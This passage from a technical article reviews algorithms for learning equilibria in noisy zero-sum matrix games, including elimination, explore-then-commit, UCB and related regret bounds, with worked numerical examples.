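Restricting the test to surviving pairs would not close the gap, because the players could drop the pairs they need to rule out a wrong pair while the wrong pair survives. Zhou and colleagues warn of this in their elimination method. If the players drop (1,1) as soon as they know it is not the smallest entry in row 1, they may no longer be able to tell whether (2,1) is the equilibrium, since that depends on comparing entries in column 1.

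### Two repairs

The cheaper repair gives each comparison a tolerance based on the two counts involved. If the averages rest on N and N′ plays, the tolerance becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{T}{4^s}\left(\frac1N + \frac1{N'}\right)},$$

which equals ε_s when both counts are k_s. In the game above, the comparison of (1,1) with a pair frozen at 41 plays then has a tolerance of 0.24 in phase 5 instead of 0.031, and the frozen average has almost no chance of removing the equilibrium. Noise influences when a pair drops out, so the guarantee must hold at every count at which the pair could have frozen. A union bound over the phases so far covers this. LUCB-G, the other algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, already uses a separate radius for each entry.

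The wider tolerance protects the equilibrium from being dropped but can also keep a wrong pair. If the only pair that could rule out the wrong one has been played 41 times and is never played again, the tolerance never falls below about 0.15, so a gain of 0.1 goes undetected however long the game lasts.

Zhou and colleagues avoid this by continuing to sample any pair that others may still need. Under their rule, the players drop a pair only when it is neither the smallest entry in its row nor the largest in its column, or when they have identified both of those entries and they are different pairs. Every surviving pair can then be compared with its best replies at full sample counts. In the simulated games used to test LUCB-G, this method also needed fewer plays than equal sampling.

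The paper's printed listing has only the first half of the rule, plus a special case for cycles of four or more pairs. In the example game, it would drop (2,2) but keep (1,2), which is the largest in its column, and (2,1), which is the smallest in its row. Since the listing stops only when at most one pair is left, a designer should add the full rule or use the certificate to decide when to stop.

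Continued sampling can add a lot of regret. In the game with the frozen average, each play of (2,1) adds 0.5 to the regret, and the players would need about 4,700 plays of it to settle the 0.05 difference in column 1, adding roughly 2,300 in total. With separate tolerances, they usually drop it after 41 or 140 plays. A sensible combination is to use separate tolerances throughout and resume sampling a dropped pair only when a surviving pair cannot be settled without it.

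A designer who knows that a saddle point exists can also eliminate pairs in a different order. *Maximin Action Identification* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Koolen, 2016) studies games in which the second player sees the first player's move, so the first player needs the row with the highest minimum. When there is a saddle point, it lies in that row. The paper's racing algorithm plays all active pairs equally often. It removes the largest entry in a row once that entry is clearly above the smallest, and removes a whole row once one of its entries is clearly below every active entry of another row. Neither step needs a pair that has already been removed. In the troublesome game, the algorithm would remove row 2 because of the 0 at (2,2) within about 140 plays per pair at the tolerances above, and the players would never have to determine whether 0.50 is greater than 0.45.

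### More plays for the likelier pairs

Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis also propose a variant that samples action pairs unevenly. After each phase, the players compute equilibrium strategies, pure or mixed, of the estimated matrix and multiply their probabilities of playing i and j to get a weight P̂(i, j) for each pair. In the next phase, they play each surviving pair k_s times, plus about P̂(i, j) k_s more.

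They describe this as a way to reduce plays of wrong pairs, but the formula only adds plays, so any saving has to come from more precise comparisons. In the example game, almost all the extra plays are of (1,1) and add nothing to the regret. With 280 plays of (1,1) and 140 of (1,2), the chance of dropping (1,2) in phase 2 rises from 84 to about 87 per cent.

The guarantee is weaker than for equal sampling. The constant on the logarithm doubles from 256σ² to 512σ². Because the players may use up to twice as many rounds per phase, Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis also halve the number of phases, and the smallest permitted λ rises from 4σ√(e/T) to 4σ(e/T)^{1/4}. In a game of 100,000 rounds, this increases the λT term from about 1,000 to about 14,400, although they say that the larger λ makes the bound tighter. With four phases the tolerance never falls below 0.125, so the players cannot reliably drop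 a pair if neither player could gain more than that by leaving it.

### The simulations

Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis compared both elimination methods with fixed-k exploration and Tsallis-INF, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that have given high rewards. They tested two-by-two games and larger ones. Each of the 100 runs lasted 10,000 rounds and used a new matrix with a unique pure equilibrium, whose entries were drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation was 0.1 or 0.2 for games with small gaps and between 0.25 and 1 for those with large gaps.

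Both elimination methods finished with lower regret than the alternatives. In the games with large gaps, Tsallis-INF had lower regret for the first thousand rounds before elimination overtook it. In the games with small gaps, Tsallis-INF's regret kept rising, which Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis interpret as a failure to identify the equilibrium. The uneven variant also did well in the larger games.

We can learn little from the fixed-k results, because k was random and averaged 1,300. In the example game, playing each pair that many times would add 1,560 to the regret during exploration, compared with about 190 for elimination.

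The comparison with Tsallis-INF is more informative, but the games with small gaps may not be harder for elimination. The same σ sets the spread of the payoffs and appears to set the noise. If so, a small-gap game is a large-gap game with everything scaled down, and elimination makes the same decisions in both because k_s does not depend on σ. Tsallis-INF uses step sizes suited to payoffs on a fixed scale, so shrinking the payoffs slows its learning. A test that held the noise constant while the gaps shrank would show whether elimination handles small gaps better than Tsallis-INF.

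The simulations measure regret as the absolute difference between the payoff and the value of the game. This measure also misses some errors. If the payoff at (2,2) in the example game were 0.5 instead of 0.6, committing to (2,2) for the whole game would count as zero regret, even though each player could gain 0.3 per round by switching.

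## When the equilibrium is mixed

Once the players of the example game know that (1,1) is the saddle point, they can play it exactly, and more data would not change what they do. In a game without a saddle point, they have to estimate probabilities, and the estimates are almost never exactly right. A player who commits to an estimate repeats the same error in every remaining round. Zhang gives this as the reason not to hold an estimated equilibrium fixed.

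Akash and Gajane use a small game that shows the problem well:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The game with payoff rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6) has no saddle point. If the row player plays row 1 with probability x, the expected payoff is 0.3 + 0.6x against column 1 and 0.6 − 0.5x against column 2. These are equal only at x\* = 0.3/1.1 ≈ 0.273, where both give the value of the game, about 0.464. A row player who commits to a probability 0.01 above x\* earns 0.005 less than the value per round against an opponent who always plays column 2. If the probability is 0.01 below x\*, the row player earns 0.006 less per round against an opponent who always plays column 1.

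With payoffs of 0 or 1, the estimate of x\* after k plays of each pair has a standard error of about 0.456/√k, so quadrupling k only halves the loss per round. In a game with a saddle point, the bound on the chance of a wrong commitment falls exponentially with k.

### Balancing exploration against a repeated error

Akash and Gajane's regret bound follows from a short calculation. Suppose the players try each of the mn pairs k times, solve the estimated matrix Â, and the row player commits to the resulting strategy p̂. Write L = ln(2mnT) and r = σ√(2L/k). With probability at least 1 − 1/T, every estimate is within r of the true payoff, and then

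$$\min_j (\hat p^\top A)_j \;\ge\; \min_j (\hat p^\top \hat A)_j - r \;\ge\; \min_j (p^{*\top} \hat A)_j - r \;\ge\; v - 2r .$$

The middle step holds because no strategy guarantees more than p̂ in the estimated matrix. The row player therefore loses at most 2r per round after committing, even to an opponent who knows A and always makes the best reply. Counting a loss of 1 for every exploration round, and adding 1 for the small chance that an estimate is outside its interval, gives

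$$R^{\text{Nash}}_T \;\le\; mnk + 2T\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2L}{k}} + 1 .$$

The first term grows with k and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$k = \Big(\frac{T\sigma\sqrt{2L}}{mn}\Big)^{2/3}, \qquad R^{\text{Nash}}_T \le 3\,(2\sigma^2 mn\,T^2 L)^{1/3} + mn + 1 ,$$

after rounding k up. Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows like $T^{2/3}$.

For a game with two actions per player, σ = 1/2 and T = 100,000, the formula gives 1,620 plays per pair and a bound of about 19,400. Exploration accounts for 6,480 of this and the repeated error for about 12,950. With ten actions per player, the bound rises to about 61,000, which is close to useless in a game of 100,000 rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1.

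The bound is very loose for the game above. After 1,620 plays per pair, the estimate of x\* is off by 0.009 on average, and the row player loses about 0.005 per round to a best-replying opponent. Over the remaining 93,520 rounds, that adds up to about 465 points, compared with the bound of 12,950. The bound is so much larger because it covers the case where every estimate is wrong by a full radius in the worst direction.

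A calculation for this game gives a better idea of how much to explore. It sums both players' gains from switching, which total 2.2 over one play of each action pair. The commitment column uses a normal approximation and assumes that both players commit to their estimated strategies.

| Plays per pair | Exploration | Commitment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 220 | 3,580 | 3,800 |
| 400 | 880 | 1,770 | 2,650 |
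| 1,620 | 3,560 | 840 | 4,400 |

The total is smallest near 400 plays, where it is about twenty times the bound of 129 on the loss in the example game with 102 plays per pair. If the horizon grows tenfold, the smallest total grows by a factor of $10^{2/3}$, or about 4.6.

Akash and Gajane believe that the $T^{2/3}$ rate is intrinsic to explore-then-commit when the equilibrium is mixed, because the committed strategy cannot improve as data accumulate. They do not prove this, and whether it holds depends on how loss is defined. Playing each of the four action pairs in their game once earns the row player a total of 0.045 more than four times the game's value. If loss is measured by Nash regret alone, cooperative exploration of this game therefore causes the row player no loss, and the trade-off between exploring and committing disappears.

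### When every row must have some probability

The bound comes from a paper about fairness. Its rows can stand for groups of people whom a system serves, and the row player must play each row with probability at least α/m, where α is between 0 and 1. Akash and Gajane show that this game is equivalent to an ordinary game with the payoffs

$$\tilde A(i,j) = (1-\alpha)A(i,j) + \alpha c_j ,$$

where c_j is the average of column j. The row player solves the new game and mixes the solution with uniform play, giving the uniform part weight α. Averaging does not magnify estimation errors, so the regret bound is the same for every α.

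The constraint usually turns a pure equilibrium into a mixed one, but sometimes the players know the proportions in advance. In the example game with α = 0.2, the new matrix has rows (0.47, 0.78) and (0.23, 0.62), and (1,1) is still the saddle point, so the row player plays row 1 with probability 0.9 and row 2 with probability 0.1. These probabilities come from α, so the row player only has to learn which row gets the larger one. If the exploration data identify that row, the committed strategy is exactly right and the later loss is zero.

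This is the case in which Akash and Gajane prove a bound that grows only like ln T. They need the new game's solution to put all its probability on one row, and they assume that the solution is unique and stable under small changes to the payoffs. The number of plays per pair is

$$k = \frac{200\,\sigma^2\kappa^2 \ln(2mnT)}{\tilde\Delta^2},$$

where $\tilde\Delta$ is the smallest margin by which the solution beats its alternatives and κ, which is at most 2 here, measures how strongly errors in the payoffs affect it. In the example game with α = 0.2, the margin is 0.24 and κ is 1.47. The formula gives about 25,500 plays per pair, slightly more than the entire horizon allows. The certificate for saddle points is much cheaper. Applied to the estimates of the new matrix, it would pass near 632 plays per pair, because the radius has to fall only to half of 0.24.

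### Matching the value or resisting exploitation

The loss in the table assumes that each player faces an opponent who exploits the error. If both players commit to estimated strategies and neither reacts, much less goes wrong. Suppose a game with two actions on each side has a mixed equilibrium in which the players use their first actions with probabilities x\* and y\*. If they use x and y instead, the expected payoff is exactly

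$$v + D\,(x - x^*)(y - y^*),$$

where D is again A(1,1) − A(1,2) − A(2,1) + A(2,2).

The two players' errors multiply in their effect on the expected payoff. If one player plays the equilibrium strategy, an error by the other does not change the payoff, because that strategy makes the other player indifferent between the actions in the support.

Maiti and colleagues distinguish between finding an ε-good pair of strategies and finding an ε-equilibrium in their work on sample complexity. A pair is ε-good if its expected payoff is within ε of the game's value. It is an ε-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. Every ε-equilibrium is ε-good, but an ε-good pair can leave both players open to exploitation.

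The paper's example is the 2×2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its value is 1/2, D is 2, and each player plays each action with probability 1/2 at equilibrium. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1. After k plays of each pair, each estimated probability has a standard error of 0.5/√k, which is about 0.07 at k = 50. If both players then use their estimated strategies, the payoff typically differs from the value by about 2 × 0.07² ≈ 0.01, but an opponent who replies optimally still gains about 0.07. Reducing that gain to 0.01 takes k = 2,500. The k needed to bring the payoff within ε of the value grows like 1/ε, while the k needed to limit an optimal opponent's gain to ε grows like 1/ε².

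For any game with two actions on each side and a unique mixed equilibrium, Maiti and colleagues prove that the necessary numbers of samples, up to logarithms and constants, are

$$\text{ε-good:}\;\; \min\Big\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\; \max\Big\{\frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}^2},\, \frac{1}{\varepsilon |D|}\Big\}\Big\}, \qquad \text{ε-equilibrium:}\;\; \min\Big\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\; \max\Big\{\frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}^2},\, \frac{\Delta_{m_2}^2}{\varepsilon^2 D^2}\Big\}\Big\}.$$

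Here $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest difference between adjacent entries, and $\Delta_{m_2}$ is the larger of two quantities, the smallest difference within a row and the smallest difference within a column. The $1/\Delta_{\min}^2$ term is the number of samples needed to decide whether the game has a saddle point. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ term comes from the fixed-count method, which works for every matrix.

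The 1/(ε|D|) term comes from a neat curvature argument. If we add a small s to A(1,1) and subtract it from A(2,2), the payoff of any fixed pair of strategies changes linearly in s, while the value of the game follows a parabola with curvature set by 1/D. A line cannot match a parabola at three points, so with s equal to −√(3ε|D|), 0 and √(3ε|D|), any fixed pair misses the value by at least 1.5ε in one of the three games. The players therefore have to tell the games apart, and detecting a shift of that size takes on the order of 1/(ε|D|) samples.

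For an ε-equilibrium, the proof raises every payoff in one row and lowers every payoff in the other by the same amount. This changes the column player's equilibrium strategy but not the row player's, so a column strategy that works in one game can be exploited in another.

The published procedures have large constants. Both begin with the ten-radii test and stop at the fixed-count cap if they haven't stopped earlier. For the diagonal matrix with σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, they work out as follows.

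| ε | ε-good, order of magnitude | ε-equilibrium, order of magnitude | ε-good procedure, plays per pair | ε-equilibrium procedure, plays per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 2,500 | about 87,000 | about 590,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 250,000 | about 1 million | about 59 million |

In this matrix the ε-equilibrium procedure always runs to the cap, because it takes its shortcut only when $\Delta_{m_2}$ is less than an eighth of |D|. Maiti and colleagues give an easier game, with 1 + √ε on the diagonal, 1 in the top right and 0 in the bottom left, where finding an ε-equilibrium takes only about 1/ε samples. Each player has one action against which the opponent's choice barely changes the payoff, and the equilibrium puts most of the probability on that action.

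In a simulation where only the game's value matters, exploration can stop at an ε-good solution, but a player whose opponent may study the committed strategy needs an ε-equilibrium.

### Finding the support

In larger games the players also have to learn which actions belong in the mixture. The elimination methods that work for saddle points can fail badly here. In Akash and Gajane's game, row 1 has an average payoff of 0.5 and row 2 has 0.45, so a rule that drops the row with the lower average would drop row 2, which the equilibrium plays with probability 0.73. The row player would then have only row 1, face column 2 every round, and earn 0.1 per round instead of the equilibrium value of 0.464. Over 100,000 rounds, that is a loss of about 36,000 points.

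Akash and Gajane say that a rule that drops the row with the lower minimum would make the same mistake. But that rule would drop row 1, whose minimum is 0.1, and keep row 2, whose minimum is 0.3. The row player would then earn 0.3 per round, which is the most that a single row can guarantee. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this amount as its benchmark for logarithmic regret. In a game with a mixed equilibrium, a learner can do well against that benchmark and still earn much less than the value of the game.

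Dropping individual pairs also fails. At every pair of this game, one player gains at least 0.3 by switching, so the elimination schedule of Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis would almost certainly drop all four pairs by the time each had been played 471 times.

When the equilibrium is unique, every row in its support earns exactly v against the column player's equilibrium mixture q\*, and every other row earns strictly less. To identify the support, the players must therefore show that each excluded row earns less than v against q\*, even though they know v and q\* only through the same noisy estimates.

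Maiti and colleagues work this out for games with any number of rows and two columns, which they call n × 2 games. A unique equilibrium has equally many rows and columns in its support, so the row player mixes at most two rows. If D is the quantity defined earlier, computed for those two rows, the gap for an excluded row i is

$$\frac{|D|}{|D| + |A(i,1) - A(i,2)|}\,\Big(v - \sum_j A(i,j)\,q^*_j\Big),$$

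and $\Delta_g$ is the smallest such gap. The fraction corrects for sensitivity to errors in q\*. A row whose two payoffs are far apart changes a lot when the estimated column mixture moves, so its shortfall is harder to measure. After the correction, the error in every row's gap is roughly two radii at most.

The algorithm has two stages:

1. Sample every pair equally until the ten-radii test passes, and return the saddle point if the estimated matrix has one.
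2. Otherwise discard every row that another row beats in both columns, and keep sampling the rest. Stop when the estimated equilibrium mixes two rows and the estimate of $\Delta_g$ is at least four radii, and return those two rows as the support.

As before, sampling stops at a cap if the test never passes. Maiti and colleagues prove that, in games with three rows, any method for finding an ε-good solution needs on the order of 1/$\Delta_g^2$ samples when ε is small enough, so the test's dependence on the gap is unavoidable.

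If Akash and Gajane's game had a third row, (0.5, 0.3), no pairwise comparison would remove it, because neither of the other rows beats it in both columns. The new row earns 0.391 against q\* = (0.455, 0.545), which is 0.073 below the value, and the corrected gap is about 0.062. With σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, the radius has to fall to about 0.015, which takes 39,300 plays per pair. The 100,000 rounds allow fewer than 17,000 plays per pair. Even the first stage would need about 23,000, because the smallest difference between entries is 0.2.

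For general games, Maiti and colleagues give a similar certificate in their study of Nash regret. The players solve the estimated matrix and take the submatrix formed by the rows and columns in the support of its equilibrium. They accept this submatrix if it is square, if the intervals imply that its own equilibrium uses every action, and if the actions outside it do worse by a large enough margin. Against the submatrix's equilibrium, every outside row must earn less than the submatrix's value and every outside column must concede more, in both cases by more than the radius times a factor that depends only on the size of the support. The proof needs only a common bound on the errors of the entries, so players who explore all pairs equally can use this test too.

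Finding the support is enough to identify a saddle point, but a mixed equilibrium also requires estimating the probabilities. In the two-row game, the smallest adjacent difference is 0.3, so 405 plays per pair are typically enough to prove that both players must mix, but the probabilities are still uncertain by a few hundredths.

### Why updating the estimate every round still costs √T

Instead of committing, the players could re-solve the estimated matrix after each round and play its latest equilibrium, which is an obvious improvement. To isolate the effect of re-solving, Maiti and colleagues give the row player a noisy observation of every entry in the matrix each round, rather than bandit feedback, so it doesn't need to explore.

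After t rounds, the estimated probability in the two-row game has an error proportional to 1/√t. An opponent who always makes the best reply gains about 0.2/√t on average in round t, which adds up to about 0.4√T over T rounds. That is roughly 126 points after 100,000 rounds and 1,265 after ten million.

Better estimation cannot remove this loss. Maiti and colleagues construct two matrices with the same value. Compared with the first, the second has payoffs that are lower by order 1/√T in column 1 and higher in column 2. Every mixture the row player can choose loses order 1/√T per round to the best reply in at least one of the two games. Telling the two games apart reliably takes more than T rounds of noisy matrices, so any learner that chooses its strategy from those observations alone has Nash regret of order √T in at least one of them.

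The argument covers a learner who plays the estimated equilibrium every round. Such a learner ignores the opponent's choices, but an opponent who exploits an error has to keep choosing the column that exploits it.

### A burn-in phase followed by adjustment

Maiti and colleagues use those choices to reduce the regret to order (log T)². Their algorithm still explores first and uses confidence tests to decide when to stop, but it then keeps changing its strategy within a small region.

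During the burn-in phase, the row player plays the equilibrium of the current average matrix. The phase ends once the support test identifies the submatrix and the concentration tests then confirm that the estimated probabilities are accurate enough. Each equilibrium probability is a ratio whose denominator is a generalisation of D, so the concentration tests require the possible error in the denominator to be small compared with the denominator. They also require every probability in the support to be far enough from 0 and 1 to leave room for adjustment. With fixed gaps, the burn-in lasts on the order of log T rounds, so even careless play during it would lose only on the order of log T.

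In the two-row game, let x′ be the estimate of x\*, the equilibrium probability of row 1, and suppose the tests show that x\* is within 0.1 of x′. The row player plays row 1 with probability x and keeps x between x′ − 0.1 and x′ + 0.1. When the opponent plays column 1, row 1's payoff is 0.6 higher than row 2's, so the player raises x by 0.6η, where η is a small step size. When the opponent plays column 2, row 1's payoff is 0.5 lower, so the player lowers x by 0.5η. If the opponent mixes the columns in equilibrium proportions, these changes cancel on average.

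Write a for the payoff advantage of row 1 in the column just played, so a is 0.6 or −0.5. The row player earns v + a(x − x\*) in that round, and the update moves x by ηa. Expanding the square of the new distance to x\* shows that the loss in the round is

$$-a(x - x^*) = \frac{(x - x^*)^2 - (x_{\text{new}} - x^*)^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta a^2}{2}.$$

When we sum over the rounds, all the squared distances cancel except the first and the last. The total loss is at most the squared starting distance divided by 2η, plus ηa²/2 for each round, whatever the opponent does. Stopping x at the edge of the interval can only move it closer to x\*, which helps the row player.

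With η = 0.01 and a starting distance of at most 0.2, the row player loses at most 3.8 points over 1,000 rounds, 2 from the starting distance and 1.8 from the steps. An opponent could win 60 points over the same rounds against a fixed strategy that is 0.1 too low. The calculation uses the true advantages, 0.6 and −0.5. The algorithm has only estimates of them, and the errors in those estimates add a term proportional to η and to the number of rounds.

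The burn-in makes the small step size possible. If the entries are accurate to within $1/\sqrt{T_1}$, the interval for x has a width of the same order, and a step size of order $1/T_1$ keeps the starting term constant. A learner without a good starting point would have to cross a much larger distance, and its best step size would give regret of order √T.

The algorithm runs this routine repeatedly, re-estimating the matrix before each run. Each run lasts about as many rounds as have already passed, so there are about log T runs. Each run loses at most an amount of order log T, so the total loss is at most of order (log T)² divided by a constant that depends on the game.

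The improvement applies only to Nash regret. Maiti and colleagues prove that an opponent can still force external regret of order √T in a two-by-two game with a mixed equilibrium, just as in rock-paper-scissors, even if the row player knows A exactly. The opponent shifts slightly away from the equilibrium mixture, and the row player cannot detect the direction of the shift in time.

The general result requires seeing the whole noisy matrix each round. With bandit feedback, Maiti and colleagues prove a similar bound only for games where each player has two actions. Zhang later removed this restriction. The constant can grow exponentially with the size of the support, because the proof controls determinants of the estimated submatrix.

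Their experiments give some reason to expect the algorithm to do better than that worst case. They used diagonal matrices with 10, 20, 50 and 100 actions per player and diagonal entries spaced evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. The opponent always made the best reply, and the horizons ranged from ten rounds to ten million, with 100 trials. At long horizons, the algorithm had lower regret than playing the estimated equilibrium every round. It also had lower regret than Hedge, a standard method that shifts probability towards the rows with the best past payoffs. On logarithmic axes, the regret curves of both alternatives approached a slope of 1/2, which corresponds to √T growth, while the algorithm's curve kept flattening. Regret did not grow exponentially with the number of actions.

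These matrices are favourable in two ways. Every action belongs to the equilibrium support, so the algorithm never had to find and exclude a row that is almost as good as those in the support, which is the most demanding part of the support test. In the largest game, the value is only about 0.005 and no payoff is negative, so even the worst strategy falls short of the value by at most that much per round.

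## Exploring against an opponent you do not control

The burn-in phase in the previous section works because the row player sees a noisy copy of the whole matrix every round. Usually the row player sees only one entry per round and the opponent picks the column, so a schedule that requires 405 plays of every row-column pair may never finish. In the example game, a sensible opponent plays column 1 every round, so the counts for (1,2) and (2,2) stay at zero. If the row player alternates between the rows while waiting for those counts to rise, the average payoff is 0.35, and over 100,000 rounds the row player falls 15,000 points short of the value of the game.

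### When a missing column does no harm

The row player in this example has no reason to wait. Suppose the opponent only ever uses the columns in some set C. A row player who solves the game restricted to those columns can guarantee

$$\max_p \min_{j \in C} (p^\top A)_j \;\ge\; \max_p \min_{j} (p^\top A)_j = v,$$

because a minimum over fewer columns cannot be smaller. An opponent who withholds a column gives up an option, and the row player earns at least the value without knowing what was in that column. In the example game, the row player only has to learn that 0.5 beats 0.2 and then play row 1.

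An opponent can mislead the row player by avoiding a column during exploration and playing it later. Akash and Gajane's game, with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6) and value 0.464, is again an example. Suppose the opponent plays column 1 while the row player tries each row 405 times. The row player averages 0.6 per round in this period, about 110 points more than the value in total, and then commits to row 1 because it looks far better. If the opponent then switches to column 2, the row player earns 0.1 per round for the remaining 99,190 rounds, about 36,000 points less than the value in total.

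Most of that loss comes from ignoring the data after committing. A row player who keeps watching observes a payoff from entry (1,2) as soon as the opponent switches, and has a good estimate of it within a few dozen rounds. The opponent cannot use a column without revealing its payoffs, so a row player who keeps learning can keep the total loss from hidden columns small.

### Optimism instead of an exploration phase

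O'Donoghue and colleagues analyse a version of the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule for multi-armed bandits that has no exploration phase. In each round the row player computes the upper limit of every entry's confidence interval, U(i, j) = Â(i, j) + r(i, j), where r(i, j) = σ√(2L/N(i, j)) and L = ln(2mnT²), and plays the equilibrium strategy of the matrix U. An entry with no data gets an upper limit at least as high as its largest possible true payoff.

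The guarantee takes one line. Let p be the row player's strategy in some round and q the opponent's. If all intervals hold, the value of U is at least v, and p earns at least the value of U against any q when the payoffs are those in U. Therefore

$$v - p^\top A q \;\le\; p^\top U q - p^\top A q \;=\; p^\top (U - A)\, q ,$$

which is at most twice the expected radius of the pair the players are about to choose. A pair with a large radius may cost a lot, but playing it shrinks the radius. The radii of a pair over N plays add up to at most about 2σ√(2LN), and the total over all pairs is largest when the plays are spread evenly, which gives a Nash regret of order √(mnTL) against any opponent, even one who knows A and the row player's current strategy.

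The published bound, for σ = 1, is 1 + 2√(mnTL). Its proof omits a factor of 2 for the error in the average and a factor of √2 in the sum. The steps above include both, which raises the constant from 2 to about 5.7. For σ = 1/2, T = 100,000 and two actions per player, the bound with the larger constant is about 9,000. The explore-then-commit bound for mixed equilibria was about 19,400 and required a cooperative opponent.

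In the example game the actual loss is far smaller. Against an opponent who always plays column 1, the row player picks whichever row has the higher upper confidence limit in that column. Row 2 stops looking better after about 130 plays, which lose about 39 points in total. The opponent never plays column 2, so the row player doesn't need to learn its payoffs.

The choice of the upper limit matters. Thompson sampling, a popular alternative for slot machines, draws a random matrix from the learner's current beliefs each round and plays its equilibrium. O'Donoghue and colleagues show how it fails with the matrix

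$$\begin{pmatrix} r & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where r is 1 but the learner initially thinks that 1 and −1 are equally likely. The value of the game is 0 and the opponent always plays column 2, so no round ever reveals r. Half the time the learner draws r = −1 and mixes the rows equally, which means playing row 2 in a quarter of all rounds and losing 1 each time. Over 100,000 rounds that is 25,000 points. A learner who always sets r to its highest plausible value plays row 1 and loses nothing. If the optimistic guess were wrong, the opponent could profit only by playing column 1, and that would correct the guess.

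Optimism also makes the row player less greedy than a learner who favours actions with high past payoffs. O'Donoghue and colleagues compared UCB with Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm that shifts probability towards such actions and ignores the matrix. In random games with ten actions for the learner and five for an opponent who changed strategy every 50 rounds, Exp3 had a slightly higher average payoff per round (1.09 against 1.00), but its payoff was negative in 9.0 per cent of rounds, compared with 3.4 per cent for UCB. When the opponent always made the best reply, UCB had the higher payoff, 0.30 against 0.18.

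### An opponent who waits

A tighter proof could not remove the √T rate. In their study of Nash regret, Maiti and colleagues construct an opponent who forces UCB to lose about √(T log T) on the game with 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, even when payoffs have no noise. The opponent stays close to the equilibrium mixture for the first half of the rounds, then always makes the best reply.

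Halfway through T = 100,000 rounds, the players have used (1,1) about 5,600 times, (1,2) and (2,1) about 11,000 times each, and (2,2) about 22,000 times. With these counts, the published radius adds a bonus of about 0.095 to the estimate for (1,1), 0.067 to those for (1,2) and (2,1), and 0.047 to the one for (2,2). The equilibrium of the inflated matrix puts probability 0.311 on row 1 instead of 1/3. The opponent then plays column 1, and the row player loses about 0.015 per round.

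The error disappears as column 1 is sampled more, but this takes some 17,000 rounds and loses about 105 points. In general the error is of order √(log T/T) and lasts for a constant fraction of the game. Maiti and colleagues point out that UCB changes its strategy by only about $T^{-3/2}$ per round, much too slowly to respond to an opponent who has found the error. The adjustment routine from the previous section changes its strategy by about 1/T per round.

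Most designers would not mind losing 105 points in 100,000 rounds. The argument matters for very long games and for showing that UCB cannot have a logarithmic guarantee.

### Making the opponent pay for hiding

The adjustment routine needs accurate estimates of all the entries before it starts. For games with two actions per player, Maiti and colleagues collect these estimates under bandit feedback by choosing the row player's strategy carefully in each round. If the opponent plays one column, the row player earns at least the value. If the opponent plays the other, the row player may earn less but observes an entry that it still needs.

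The procedure begins by playing both rows equally often until their average payoffs in one column, say column 1, differ by at least ten confidence radii. The better entry in any column is at least v, the value of the game, because otherwise the column player could hold the row player below v by playing that column. Playing the row with the higher average in column 1 is therefore safe whenever the opponent plays column 1.

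In Akash and Gajane's game, where v = 0.464, the later steps use these strategies:

| Chance of playing row 1 | Payoff against column 1 | Payoff against column 2 | What the costly column reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | (1,2), every time |
| 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.23 | (2,2), in 27% of rounds |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | (2,1), every time |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.55 | (1,1), in 10% of rounds |

While always playing row 1, the row player also spends one round mixing the rows equally each time the opponent uses column 2. The probabilities 0.73 and 0.10 come from the estimated payoffs. The row player plays the less attractive row with probability equal to a third of the estimated difference between the two entries in the other row, which is small enough to keep the payoff against the safe column above the game's value. After targeting one entry, the row player switches to a strategy that targets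 another, so the opponent cannot prevent any entry from being sampled without losing points. Exploration stops early if the estimates show a saddle point or a row that is better in both columns.

The Nash regret is at most

$$\frac{c_1 \ln T}{\Delta_{\min}^3} + \frac{c_2 (\ln T)^2}{\Delta_{\min}^2},$$

where Δ_min is the smallest difference between adjacent entries and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The cube appears because the row player needs on the order of ln T/Δ_min² samples of an entry, and may have to wait about 1/Δ_min rounds for each, since the exploring row has a probability proportional to an estimated difference.

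The ten-radii rule causes large losses in short games. If the opponent in the example game always plays column 1, the row player mixes the rows equally until the radius falls to 0.03. With σ = 1/2 and T = 100,000, this takes about 25,600 rounds, and the row player loses about 3,800 points, roughly a hundred times what UCB loses against the same opponent.

Maiti and colleagues tested the algorithm on the diagonal game against three opponents, with 128 trials at each horizon from ten rounds to a hundred million. One opponent played the equilibrium for the first half of the game and best replies after that. Another played best replies throughout. The third chose between equilibrium play and best replies in the first half, depending on the row player's strategy, and then played only best replies. At long horizons the new algorithm had lower regret than UCB and Exp3 against all three. On logarithmic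 axes, the curves for UCB and Exp3 approached the slope of 1/2 that √T growth predicts, while the new algorithm's curve kept flattening. All the tests used one matrix, with a smallest difference of 1/3, so they give little evidence about games with small differences, where the cube in the bound would matter most.

### Larger games

O'Donoghue and colleagues conjectured that no regret bound growing like log T could hold in general against every opponent. Bounds of order (log T)² come very close to contradicting this. Zhang proves such a bound for games of any size with the Optimistic Payoff Balancing algorithm, which doesn't require a unique equilibrium or a known horizon.

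To handle hidden columns, the algorithm sets each entry to 1, the highest possible payoff, until the players have played it h times, and then uses its average. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so this optimistic guess overstates the payoff by at most 2 and does so at most h times per entry. The total loss from hidden entries is therefore at most 2mnh, no matter how long the opponent hides them or when they appear.

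The other difficulty is that the opponent can play some columns much more often than others, so the row player's estimates of different columns have very different errors. Zhang's algorithm processes the columns from the best sampled to the worst. It lets the strategy change more in directions that depend on poorly sampled columns, and adjusts it after every observed opponent action. If an opponent favours some columns to keep the others uncertain, the row player gains enough extra payoff from these adjustments to offset the loss from the estimation errors.

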